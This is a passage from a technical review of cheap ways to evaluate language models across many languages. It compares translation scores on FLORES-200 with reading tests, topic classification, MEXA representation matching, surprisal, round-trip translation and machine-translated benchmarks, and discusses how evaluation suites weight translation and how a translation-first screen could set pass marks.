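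Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) designed *MultiLoKo* so that researchers can separate the language of a question from its subject. It has 500 questions in each of 31 languages, written separately for each language on topics of local interest. Human translators then translated the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages. Researchers can ask the same question about Sweden in Swedish and in English, or compare questions about Sweden with questions translated from English, all in Swedish.

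None of the 11 models tested did well, and scores varied widely between languages. The language of a question substantially affected whether a model could answer it. Replacing local questions with translations from English changed the best models' scores by more than 20 points in some languages, so a test built on English questions can give a badly wrong estimate of how much a model knows about what matters to speakers of a language. FLORES-200 can't measure this knowledge either, because its texts also come from English.

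Defenders can reply that a person can understand a language without knowing a particular fact. Someone from Madrid may fail a Peruvian driving test despite speaking perfect Spanish. Skorobogat and colleagues found evidence for this view when they sorted by hand the mistakes that a large Qwen3 reasoning model made on INCLUDE in 11 languages. Most were factual errors, and in Bengali and Chinese more than 96% were gaps in knowledge rather than misreadings of the question or the answer choices.

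They also compared six models on INCLUDE and on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge in English. The models ranked in a similar order on both, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83, so INCLUDE may measure general knowledge more than ability in any particular language. However, the sample was small and consisted of three models in two versions each, one that reasons before answering and one that does not.

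The reply supports using translation to test comprehension, but not using it in place of tests like INCLUDE and MultiLoKo. Someone asking about Peruvian traffic law needs the right answer, regardless of why a model can't give it.

### Facts known in only one language

Defenders of FLORES-200 as a proxy can attribute some failures to missing knowledge rather than poor language understanding. This defense is weaker when a model knows a fact in one language but cannot recall it in another, because transferring knowledge between languages is part of cross-lingual understanding. In early 2025, even the best of eight models tested on ECLeKTic, a benchmark by Goldman and colleagues, often failed to transfer facts this way.

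ECLeKTic assumes that a model learned a fact in the language whose Wikipedia covers it, but the model's training data may have included that fact in several languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) deals with this by controlling the training text. It further trains an English-trained model on Persian text that contains nothing about the people and things in the test, so anything the model can say about them in Persian has to come from English.

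The model's transfer score was 39.9%, against a floor of 26.0% that it could have reached without any transfer. Its accuracy on the comparison facts was 24.4%, slightly below the floor. The study concludes that some knowledge passed from English into Persian but most did not.

*Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (2026) describes an even more tightly controlled test that uses made-up people, each with a name, dates of birth and death, and a place of residence. Researchers train a model on questions and answers about these people in one language, then ask it about them in another. Because the people do not exist, the model cannot have read about them in the second language.

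Translation scores could easily miss cases where a model has learned a fact but cannot recall it in another language. A model can translate "Where did she live?" into Persian without recalling where anyone lived. Translation therefore cannot replace tests of knowledge, even for facts the model has already learned. It can still serve as a first screen, provided that evaluators do not treat a pass as proof that the model's knowledge is available in the language.

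The self-translate method could show how serious the limit is in practice. Researchers could take facts that a model can recall in English and ask about each one twice, once in Persian and once in the model's own English translation of the Persian question. If the model answered only the translated question correctly, it could translate the question but could not recall the fact when asked in Persian. If such cases were common in languages with high translation scores, those scores would be a poor indicator of how much knowledge speakers of those languages can get from the model. If they were rare, most of the missing knowledge would be missing in English too, and the defenders' distinction between language and knowledge would hold up better.

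## Other cheap measures of multilingual ability

Other inexpensive tests can also measure a model's ability in many languages. Some use the FLORES-200 sentences for a task other than translation, and others need no human translations.

| Measure | Material in each language | Score | Languages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Reference translations | Quality of the model's translations | About 200 |
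| Reading test (Belebele) | Passages and questions | Share of questions answered correctly | 122 variants |
| Topic classification | Sentences | Share of topics recognised | 205 |
| Internal similarity (MEXA) | About 100 sentences | Share of sentences that match their English versions inside the model | Up to about 1,400 |
| Surprisal | Sentences | How hard the model finds the text to predict | Up to 275 |
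| Round-trip translation | None | How much of an English text survives translation there and back | 29 |
| Machine-translated benchmarks | None | Share of questions answered correctly | 198 |

### Reading and topic tests

Belebele has 900 multiple-choice questions about 488 FLORES passages. Bandarkar and colleagues had the questions written in English and then professionally translated. The answers are in the passages, so the questions require close reading but little outside knowledge. A simple classifier that used only which words occurred got 28% right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Four of the researchers each answered about 30 of the English questions and averaged 97.6%.

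In 2023, small models trained on a balanced mix of about 100 languages could read more languages than much larger models trained mostly on English:

| Model | Parameters | English | Average of all variants | Variants with at least 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoXLM | 0.55 billion | 81% | 60% | 71% |
| XLM-V | 1.2 billion | 78% | 60% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Undisclosed | 88% | 51% | 44% |
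| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 91% | 48% | 39% |

The small models had an advantage because the researchers trained them on similar questions machine-translated into every language. But even when trained only on English questions, InfoXLM reached 50% in two thirds of the variants.

The best English-centred models have since overtaken them. According to *MEXA*, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters averaged 77% over 116 languages, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion averaged 71%. These averages exclude a few variants, such as Hindi in Latin letters, but even chance-level scores on those variants would lower the averages only slightly. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 57%, slightly less than InfoXLM, which is about a fifteenth of its size, so balanced training still achieved a lot for a small model. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

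Across 15 languages and three small models, scores on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Adding a language to Belebele costs more than adding one to a translation test, because someone must translate the questions and answers as well as the passages. A cheaper version, used by da Silva and Eicher, keeps the questions in English and changes only the language of the passage. That would extend the test to 83 more FLORES languages, though it would measure only comprehension.

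Topic classification takes even less work. Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023) had four people label the English FLORES sentences by topic for *SIB-200*, and applied the same labels to the translations. The labelling took about 33 hours. The final set has 1,004 sentences and seven topics, including sports, health and politics.

In 2023, GPT-4 identified the correct topic for 77% of sentences in English but averaged 49% across all languages. The English score is low partly because the topics overlap. The annotators agreed only moderately, differing for example on whether a sentence about the heart is science or health.

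A high score on SIB-200 is weak evidence of understanding, because a few words are often enough to identify a sentence's topic. A simple classifier with no prior knowledge of any language averaged 63% after learning from 701 labelled sentences which words go with which topic. A low score is more informative, since a model that can't tell sport from politics in Wolof probably can't read Wolof. Evidence that SIB-200 predicts other benchmarks is mostly indirect. Al Ali and colleagues found that measures of internal similarity correlate with scores on both SIB-200 and Belebele.

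### Matching sentences inside the model

*MEXA* introduced the closest alternative to measuring translation quality. It checks whether a model's representations of a sentence and its English translation are more similar to each other than to those of any other sentence, so the model doesn't have to generate text.

For each sentence, the method averages the model's internal numbers for the tokens. Later tokens get more weight, since their representations take in more of the sentence. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every sentence in the language and every English sentence, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The score for a layer is:

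μ = (number of sentences i where c_ii is greater than c_ij and c_ji for every other j) / n

Here c_ij is the similarity between sentence i in the language and sentence j in English, and n is the number of sentences. Suppose the similarities for three Swahili sentences are:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili 1 | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Swahili 2 | 0.82 | **0.88** | 0.89 |
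| Swahili 3 | 0.79 | 0.84 | **0.91** |

Sentences 1 and 3 count as matches because their bold values are the highest in both their row and column. Sentence 2 doesn't, because it is slightly closer to English sentence 3. The score is therefore 2/3. The final score is usually the average over all layers.

The example also shows why MEXA doesn't just average the values in bold. In some languages, a model represents even unrelated sentences as very similar. For the first Gemma model, the average similarity of translations correlated with Belebele scores at 0.77, compared with 0.93 for MEXA.

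With 100 sentences, even five matches are unlikely to be luck. If the similarities were random, each sentence would have a 1 in 199 chance of matching, and the chance of five or more matches would be about 1 in 6,000.

The researchers tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. These are the average correlations across languages within a model:

| Parallel text | Belebele | MMLU (academic subjects) | ARC (science questions) |
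|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Bible | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

These correlations are about as high as the best ones for translation. They are also averages over nine models, while the best-known translation results come from Phi-4 alone. MMLU and ARC don't share passages with FLORES-200, so shared text can't explain their correlations. But both were machine-translated, and they cover just over 30 languages, so most of the evidence for low-resource languages comes from Belebele, as it does for translation.

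Using Bible translations extends coverage to 1,401 combinations of language and script, but makes the measure somewhat less accurate. Their spelling is sometimes out of date, and much of the text is already in models' training data. In one large collection of training text, exact Bible sentences appeared in 92 times as many documents as exact FLORES sentences.

MEXA measures how well a language connects to a model's English, so a good match is of little use if the English is weak. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters matched more sentences than OLMo but scored lower on Belebele, 30% to 36%, because it did much worse in English. To predict the result of a test with four possible answers, one can therefore multiply by the English score:

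expected score = 1/4 + 3/4 × μ × English score

When μ comes from the best layer, which works better for Belebele, the predicted average for the largest Llama 3.1 is 80%, close to the actual 77%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the predicted average is 67%, but the actual average is 55%. Fitting a line to each model's results would be more accurate, but it requires benchmark scores in some languages.

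The method needs access to a model's internal numbers, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude. It also doesn't measure whether a model can write a language, so it complements translation out of English, which does.

### How predictable the text is

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so one could simply measure how well they predict text in each language. The usual measure is perplexity:

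perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(token))

P is the probability the model gave to each token, and n is the number of tokens. A lower score is better. Testing on translations of the same sentences keeps the subject matter constant across languages. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) argued that differences in score between languages then reflect the quality of the models, unless translators added or removed information.

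Dividing by the number of tokens can make perplexity misleading when comparing languages. Suppose the natural logarithms of the token probabilities for a sentence add up to −60 in each of two languages. If the tokenizer splits the sentence into 20 tokens in one language and 30 in the other, the perplexities are 20 and 7.4. The second language looks much easier, although the model assigned the sentence the same probability in both.

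*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measured this bias with 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of each other. On FLORES-200, perplexity had a Spearman correlation of −0.93 with the number of tokens, so it mostly reflected how finely the tokenizer split the text. Dividing by characters or bytes caused similar problems. For example, Chinese ranked last because it uses so few characters. The total surprisal of a sentence, which is not divided by length, had no significant correlation with any of these lengths.

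Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, raise the more basic objection that two sentences can mean the same thing and still differ in how predictable they are. In their invented example, a Spanish sentence about playing chess has a perplexity of 20. The English translation "Do you know how to play chess" has a perplexity of 22, while "Can you play chess" has 18, so the choice of translation determines which language looks easier. They conclude that the existing measures are not comparable across all languages. *Apples to Apples?* found that total surprisal is more stable than the alternatives when the wording changes, so using it reduces the problem but does not remove it.

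A related measure, Information Parity, divides a model's total surprisal for an English text by its total surprisal for the translation. A value of 1 means the model predicts both equally well. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) calculated it on BOUQuET, which has parallel text in 275 languages. The paper adapted models to single languages, which can make them worse at English, and this would raise the ratio even if they hadn't improved in the other language. It therefore took the English surprisal from a fixed model.

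These experiments test whether the comparison is fair, not whether a model that predicts Yoruba text well can also answer questions about it. Contamination is also likely to affect prediction scores more than translation scores. A Yoruba sentence in the training data becomes easier to predict even if it appears without its translation, but Kocyigit and colleagues found that such single-language exposure had little effect on translation scores.

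### Translating there and back

Round-trip translation requires no material in the language being tested. A model translates an English text into, say, Hausa, then translates its own Hausa back into English, and the evaluator compares the two English texts.

Specialists long distrusted round-trip translation. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives the example of "tit for tat", which a website turned into meaningless Portuguese and then perfectly back into "tit for tat". In another case, a decent Italian translation came back as garbled English. Even a round trip through two good human translators would rarely reproduce the original words.

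Somers then tested the method on four texts and five free translation websites. The BLEU scores of the round trips had a correlation of −0.04 with those of the outward translations. With another measure of shared words, the correlation was 0.61, which he still considered far too low. The systems of the time often resorted to translating word by word, so the return trip recovered the original words even when the outward translation made no sense. Somers noted that BLEU gives high scores to such round trips, and that human ratings might give a different result.

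*Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) argued that the method works if it compares meaning rather than shared words. Two studies from 2026 do this with language models as judges. The judges only need to know English, so there is no need to find one that understands Hausa.

Skorobogat and colleagues tested the six models from their INCLUDE comparison on round-trip translation through seven well-resourced languages. The translation scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with user ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), so the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent models. The correlation between INCLUDE scores and the same ratings was −0.26. This is some of the best evidence that translation scores can indicate which models people prefer, but it covers few models and no low-resource languages.

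For their benchmark, Lost in Translation, the same researchers sent 200 texts through chains of four languages. On chains of well-resourced languages, 97% of Gemini 3 Flash's results met the standard for a usable translation. On the two chains with low-resource languages, 59% did, compared with 32% for the next best model. These scores are weak evidence of a model's ability in any one language, because if a text fails after passing through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, the fault could lie in any of them.

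A further test used idioms, ambiguous words and other difficult cases to address the old objections. The models ranked in nearly the same order as before, and when told to translate faithfully, they tended to reproduce awkward wording instead of repairing it. This makes hidden errors less likely. But both rankings come from round trips, so their agreement doesn't prove that the intermediate translations were good. A model that left the text in English would get a perfect score, so evaluators should at least check that the intermediate text is in the target language.

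Round trips through one language at a time are more useful for comparing languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) used 100 English sentences and 29 languages, including Fijian and Kinyarwanda. Three small language models scored the returned sentences from 1 to 5, counting "raining heavily" as a perfect match for "raining cats and dogs". On 300 round trips, their average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional annotators. The annotators also compared English with English, so this validates the models' scoring but not the translations in between.

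The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. This link to the amount of text is closer than the one Massoud and Ahmadi found with their public counts, and it strengthens the suspicion that translation quality largely reflects how much text a model has seen. As a rough guide, if Phi-4's translation and reading scores both correlated this strongly with the amount of web text, their correlation of 0.94 with each other would fall to 0.77 after controlling for that amount.

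Burkert and colleagues also asked models to spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. Models that translated well often did little better than chance, and the two abilities correlated only moderately across models. The linguists had kept the sentences that models found hardest, so the low scores exaggerate how bad models are at spotting errors. Even so, translation quality is a poor basis for choosing a model for a Finnish grammar checker.

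### Machine-translating the benchmarks

Researchers can machine-translate a benchmark and test models on it directly instead of predicting their scores. Rajaee et al. used an NLLB model to translate four tests of reasoning and paraphrase into 198 languages, then tested the multilingual models XLM-R, BLOOMZ and Aya on them.

The researchers compared scores on machine and professional translations where both existed. The paper reports an average difference of less than 1.5 percentage points in its introduction and about 2.6 in its results, while the scores in its table differ by about 2 on average. The difference was much larger for some languages. On XCOPA, a test of cause and effect where guessing would give 50%, XLM-R scored 66% on the human Swahili translation and 58% on the machine one. In Quechua, it scored 49% on the human translation and 59% on the machine one.

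The order of the languages changed less. Across ten combinations of model and test, the Spearman correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 and averaged 0.87. The introduction gives a higher average, 0.95.

The larger test also showed that the languages researchers usually choose can be misleading. The table compares average scores on machine-translated questions in the low-resource languages of the original tests with those in the larger set.

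| Model and test | Usual low-resource languages | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, XCOPA | 66.4% | 61.7% |
| BLOOMZ, XCOPA | 63.0% | 54.3% |
| BLOOMZ, XStoryCloze (story endings) | 79.4% | 64.5% |
| Aya, XStoryCloze | 85.5% | 86.4% |

According to the introduction, the usual selection of languages overstates performance by up to 4 points, but the gap reaches nearly 15 for BLOOMZ and is slightly negative for Aya. The translations may cause some of the drop, since NLLB translates worse into languages with less text, and the questions in the added languages are therefore probably worse. Professional translations exist mostly for better-resourced languages, so researchers can't check the error where it is likely to be largest.

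Automatic filtering did not reliably help. The researchers had a language model mark translation errors, then removed questions with more than two major errors. On the story test, filtering closed the gap between Aya's scores on the human and machine versions in Arabic but more than doubled it in Basque.

Better translation methods can prevent some errors. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, point out that questions and answers in many benchmarks are translated separately, so their grammar may not match. Grammatical gender can also reveal an answer. If a French test asks whether the trophy or the suitcase is "trop grand", the masculine adjective fits only *trophée*, so a model can answer without comparing their sizes.

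Their remedy is to translate the question and answers together, generate several versions, have a language model rank them, and correct the best one. Language models tend to rank the first option higher, so each version appears once in every position. The method improved on existing translations in eight European languages, including Ukrainian and Estonian. It needs a model that already writes the language well, so it will help least in languages such as Jinghpaw.

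### Whether translation is the best of them

The evidence for MEXA is at least as good as the evidence for translation when comparing languages within a model whose weights are public. Belebele's passages with English questions test comprehension alone more directly than either. Translation has the advantages of working on closed models and testing whether a model can write the language. Round-trip translation shares both advantages but can't show which direction caused an error.

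Researchers could easily compare these measures directly, because the 14 models that Issaka and colleagues tested all have public weights. They could calculate MEXA scores and total surprisal for those models on the same FLORES sentences, then see which measure best predicts Belebele and Global MMLU scores in languages not used to fit the prediction. If MEXA predicted those scores as well with 100 sentences as translation does with a thousand, translation would be worth the extra work mainly for closed models and for testing how well a model writes.

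## Translation as a core task in evaluation suites

An evaluation suite is a set of benchmarks that researchers run together to compare models on many abilities. Issaka and colleagues point out that many suites now include translation as a core task, citing P-MMEval as an example. But both of P-MMEval's averages exclude translation. Other suites count it towards a model's overall score, and one relies on it heavily for languages that have few other tests.

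### How five suites use translation

*P-MMEval* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) combines eight datasets in ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese, Korean, Thai, French, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The tasks are translation, inference, text completion, coding, mathematics, logic, exam questions and instruction following. For translation, models translate 1,012 FLORES-200 sentences per language and receive a BLEU score. The results table has one average for the two tests of understanding, another for five specialised abilities, and a separate column for translation.

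Averaging the translation score with the other scores would be risky. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 16.6 BLEU, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion scored 29.3, although the larger model did far better on every other task. Something other than translation ability, such as extra text around the translations, probably lowered the larger model's score. Llama 3.1 averages 70.0 on the five specialised tasks, ahead of Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) at 68.6. With translation as a sixth task, it would have fallen behind, with 61.1 to Gemma 2's 64.2.

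The language of the prompt also affects translation scores. When Zhang and colleagues gave the open models instructions in English instead of the language being tested, the average translation score fell from 30.0 to 24.3. On five other datasets, the same change shifted scores by about two points at most. The researchers report that the models answered in English, though the size of the drop suggests they did so only some of the time.

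*BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. Eight of its ten tasks test instruction following, coding, mathematics, science, long documents and the use of software tools. For most of these, software translated the English questions, three native speakers corrected each translation, and GPT-4o-mini chose the final version.

The other two tasks are translation. One uses general texts from FLORES-200, TED talks and the 2024 WMT competition. The other, called domain translation, reuses the suite's own questions and their corrected translations. It requires knowing specialist vocabulary and recognizing what should stay untranslated, such as computer code. The suite reports separate spBLEU scores for each task and direction, with no overall average.

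Models that translated well from English usually did well on other tasks, though the correlation was only moderate. Domain translation generally predicted performance on those tasks better than general translation did. Across the 18 models in the main table, the Spearman correlation between scores on general translation from English and on science questions comes to 0.46. It rises to 0.66 without the four models that had extra training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The table compares one of these four with a version of Llama that has the same number of parameters, 70 billion, but lacks the extra training.

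| Model | Science | Coding problems | General translation from English | Domain translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 42.6 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.3 with R1 training | 46.1 | 54.8 | 26.0 | 47.6 |

Huang and colleagues report that models with this training often repeated themselves or mixed languages when they translated, so someone who looked only at translation would conclude that the training had made the models worse.

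*SEA-HELM*, a suite for Southeast Asia by Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025), covers Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Models translate FLORES sentences in both directions, and MetricX-24 scores the translations. Translation and summarisation together form one of the six or seven areas that make up a language's score. If the two directions count as one task, translation contributes 7% or 8% of that score.

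*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) averages 15 tasks across 64 African languages. One of the tasks is translation, which draws on four collections, including FLORES and NTREX-128. Nearly all of the translation is from English. A cheaper version of the suite has seven tasks, so if tasks count equally, translation's share of the average rises from 7% to 14%.

*The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) presents the suite with the widest coverage, a website that automatically tests new models in up to 200 languages. The models translate FLORES+ sentences from and into each language, and each direction gets its own spBLEU score. Pomerenke et al. consider translation from a language easier to compare, because the models always translate into the same sample of other languages.

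The Monitor's tests of knowledge, science and mathematics cover roughly 100 languages, some of them only through machine translation. For most other languages, the score must come from translation and topic classification, which both use FLORES sentences. Each model is tested on only ten items per task in each language. A model that would answer half of all such questions correctly has about a one in six chance of scoring 30% or less on ten of them. Averaging over many languages reduces this error, but the score of one model in one language is very rough.

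| Suite | Languages | Translation texts | Place in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-MMEval | 10 | FLORES-200 | Outside both averages |
| BenchMAX | 17 | FLORES-200, TED, WMT24, own questions | No overall average |
| SEA-HELM | 5 | FLORES-200 | 7% to 8% of a language's score |
| AfroBench | 64 | Four collections | One of 15 tasks |
| AI Language Proficiency Monitor | Up to 200 | FLORES+ | Part of the average |

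Developers' own reports have tended to use other tests. Huang and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that MGSM, a mathematics test, had become the most common multilingual test in leading developers' reports. Translated versions of MMLU were also common.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) does use a suite that includes translation. The report describes models that AI Singapore adapted for Southeast Asian languages and tested on an updated version of SEA-HELM, its own suite. The larger model's overall score rose from 49.3 to 63.4. Its training data included English texts paired with regional languages, in both directions, so the developers trained the model on translation, a task in the original suite. Higher translation scores can explain only a little of the gain. With the original weights, ten more points in translation would add less than one point to a language's score.

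### Three roles for translation

An evaluation suite may include translation because users want it, because it is part of a broader ability, or because a language has no other test. Each reason requires different evidence.

Wu and colleagues classified 10,000 chatbot requests in each of six languages, and translation made up 5% to 6% of the non-English requests. Writing accounted for 30% to 45%. The requests came from two websites used largely for research, so ordinary users' requests may differ. A suite that treats translation as a skill mainly needs a metric that agrees with human raters on the kinds of text users want translated. BenchMAX comes closest to meeting this need because it includes specialised text.

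The weight of translation in an overall score also needs a justification. Translation might reasonably count for half of a tourist chatbot's score, but that would make little sense for a coding assistant.

Translation can stand in for missing tests only if it predicts the results those tests would have given, and including it in an average does not show that it does. A Monitor score based only on FLORES sentences may look like one that also includes mathematics and exam questions, so the website would be clearer if it marked the difference.

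### How an average can decide the ranking

Combining BLEU with accuracy causes problems because the two have different scales. The invented scores below show how. The rescaled columns use the method of Pomerenke and colleagues, called min-max normalisation:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

| Model | BLEU | Mathematics | Plain average | Rescaled BLEU | Rescaled mathematics | Rescaled average |
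|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 50 | 100 | 67 | 83 |
| B | 30 | 80 | 55 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B wins on the plain average because its 20-point lead in mathematics is larger than A's 10-BLEU lead in translation. But 10 BLEU is half the gap between the best and worst translators, while 20 points is only a third of the gap in mathematics. Rescaling the scores by these gaps puts A first.

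A plain average gives more weight to tests with more widely spread scores. In P-MMEval, mathematics scores range from 12 to 94 and BLEU scores from 16 to 48, so mathematics would influence the ranking more even if each counted as one task. If BLEU were on a scale of 0 to 1, translation would have almost no effect on the ranking.

Rescaling has its own weakness because each model's result depends on the other models. If C had solved 50% of the mathematics problems instead of 20%, A's rescaled mathematics score would be 33 and its average 67. B would then be ahead, although neither A nor B had changed. A website that keeps adding models will have this problem whenever a new one sets a record or does unusually badly.

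Susanto and colleagues avoid that by rescaling from fixed points, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. Scores then stay the same when new models arrive, but tests with a wide spread still have more influence. The safest choice is to publish the scores separately, as Huang and colleagues do. Readers can then weight them to suit their purpose, though they lose the convenience of a single number.

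### Which benchmarks agree with human judgments

One way to choose weights would be to favour tests that agree with users. The comparison by Wu and colleagues with votes on Chatbot Arena, mentioned earlier, shows which ones do. The table gives each benchmark's lowest and highest Spearman correlation across five widely spoken languages, where the study has a figure:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Lowest | Highest |
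|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | School mathematics | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a text sensibly | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding false beliefs | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Global MMLU | Exam questions, human translation | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | Exam questions, machine translation | 0.30 | 0.47 |
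| XQuAD | Finding answers in a passage | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Wu and colleagues think mathematics and science do best because reasoning depends less on language and suffers less from bad translation. They also stress that Global MMLU agrees with users better than the machine-translated version does, but the difference is never more than 0.03, which is too small to mean much with 30 models. If careful translation helps so little, translation errors are probably not the main reason the exam questions agree poorly with users.

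In the one case tested, scores on locally written questions matched human votes more closely. The correlation with votes from people writing in Chinese was 0.68 for CMMLU, which uses real Chinese exams, and 0.49 for Global MMLU. The two tests also differ in subject matter, so the questions' original language may not be the only cause.

This ranking does not cover translation, because none of the eight benchmarks tests it, and the survey in the same study also excluded translation datasets. The nearest substitute is the round-trip experiment by Skorobogat and colleagues, in which translation results agreed closely with user ratings, but it covered only six models, in well-resourced languages. Running FLORES-200 on the same 30 models would fill the gap at little cost.

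### Arguments for and against including it

The strongest arguments for including translation are its language coverage and low cost. FLORES-200 already covered all ten of P-MMEval's languages, while the other seven datasets had gaps. Zhang and colleagues filled the gaps using GPT-4o and had professional translators check the output. The translators changed 82.5% of the Japanese items for HellaSwag and 51% of those for a logic test. Adding a language that GPT-4o knew less well would have taken more work.

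Translation also requires a model to generate text. About two thirds of the papers surveyed by Wu and colleagues used only tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, such as classification. A model can rank differently on these tasks than on tasks that require writing. Among the four small models Huang and colleagues compared, Qwen2.5-7B came last on older tests with fixed answers but first at following instructions and completing code. Translation is a limited form of writing, however, since the source text determines the content.

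Critics object that FLORES measures every language by how well it expresses what English speakers wrote. Defenders can reply that nearly all the other tests in P-MMEval and BenchMAX also began in English, so removing translation would not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues saw the effect of origin in their logic test, which comes from Chinese. When models answered its English version correctly, they were exceptionally likely to answer the Chinese version correctly too. Chinese did not stand out this way on tests that began in English. The defenders' reply is fair, but it supports adding local tests and does not justify FLORES itself.

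Another objection is that models tuned to translate can score well on translation but may be poor at everything else. In a suite with many tasks, such a model gains little overall because it loses points elsewhere. The objection is much stronger when translation is the only test in a language, since there is no other score to show the weakness.

The metrics are also least reliable in the languages with the fewest other tests. Huang and colleagues found that specialised text adds to the difficulty. Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) scored 85.5 spBLEU when translating coding problems into Chinese but only 40.0 for mathematics problems. On xCOMET, the same translations scored 45 for coding and 86 for mathematics. Coding problems contain a lot of text that a model only has to copy, which inflates spBLEU.

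Huang and colleagues also measured how well models could solve the translated problems. With Gemma's Swahili translations of coding problems, models kept 89% of the score they achieved with human translations. With Qwen2.5-72B's translations they kept 93%, although Gemma's had a far higher spBLEU score (76 to 49). A suite can test reading through translation into English instead, but it still has no dependable way to score writing in many low-resource languages.

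The last objection is that funders may decide a language with a good translation score needs no tests of its own. Issaka and colleagues raise this danger themselves, and warn that a verdict of "good enough" could also hide harms that translation does not reveal. They reply that many communities now have no evidence at all, and that a cheap score would at least make them visible. Pomerenke and colleagues likewise want their website to show donors where help is most urgent.

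There is little evidence on which effect is larger. SEA-HELM and AfroBench show that a suite can include both translation and local tests. SEA-HELM has 150 questions about everyday situations in the Philippines, written with Filipino speakers, and AfroBench has a new test of restoring missing accents and tone marks in five African languages. But both suites were backed by organisations that wanted such tests, and many languages have no organisation like that.

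### Translation-first screening

Issaka and colleagues propose to use translation before other tests instead of averaging it with them. Their advice amounts to this procedure:

1. Have the model translate a parallel corpus such as FLORES-200 from English into each language.
2. Score the translations, normally with xCOMET. BLEU can serve as a rough substitute where computing power is short.
3. Use the scores to decide which combinations of model and language deserve further tests.
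4. Run other benchmarks on those combinations. Do so in any case for abilities that translation predicts poorly, such as mathematics and regional knowledge, and before uses where mistakes are serious, such as health care.
5. State in the results which texts and metrics were used, and what translation scores cannot show.

The procedure has no pass mark and leaves open whether the languages that pass or those that fail should get the further tests. A company that wants to launch a chatbot would check the languages that pass, while a foundation looking for neglected languages would be more interested in those that fail. In either case, the further test may not exist, and step 4 would then mean paying someone to make one.

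Any pass mark will produce two kinds of error. A false pass is a language that the model translates well enough but handles badly in other tasks. A false fail is a language that the model handles well despite a low translation score. Raising the mark reduces false passes and increases false fails, and the best choice depends on what each costs:

total cost = false passes × cost of each + false fails × cost of each

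Suppose a screen of 100 languages gives these invented results:

| Pass mark | False passes | False fails | Cost to a clinic | Cost to a research team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 2 | 122 | 18 |
| Middle | 5 | 8 | 58 | 29 |
| High | 1 | 20 | 30 | 61 |

The clinic will use the chatbot in every language that passes, so patients could get wrong advice after a false pass. It should choose the high pass mark because it considers a false pass ten times as bad as a false fail, which only means that it keeps using interpreters. The research team will run full benchmarks on every language that passes, so a false pass wastes one round of testing. The team should choose the low mark because a false fail removes a language from the study, which it considers three times as bad.

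Some errors come from how the evaluator runs the screen. Issaka and colleagues used an English prompt, and in P-MMEval, English instructions lowered the open models' scores by almost six BLEU points on average. A model could fail for that reason alone, so evaluators should check which language the output is in before they score it. For languages missing from xCOMET's training text, such as Cebuano, they should also compare its scores with a lexical metric.

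Two cutoff scores would be safer than one. Languages with very high or very low translation scores would get a provisional verdict, and those in between would get a reading test, for example with passages in the language and questions in English. Evaluators should also give the reading test to a random sample of the languages outside the middle group to estimate how many of the provisional verdicts are wrong.
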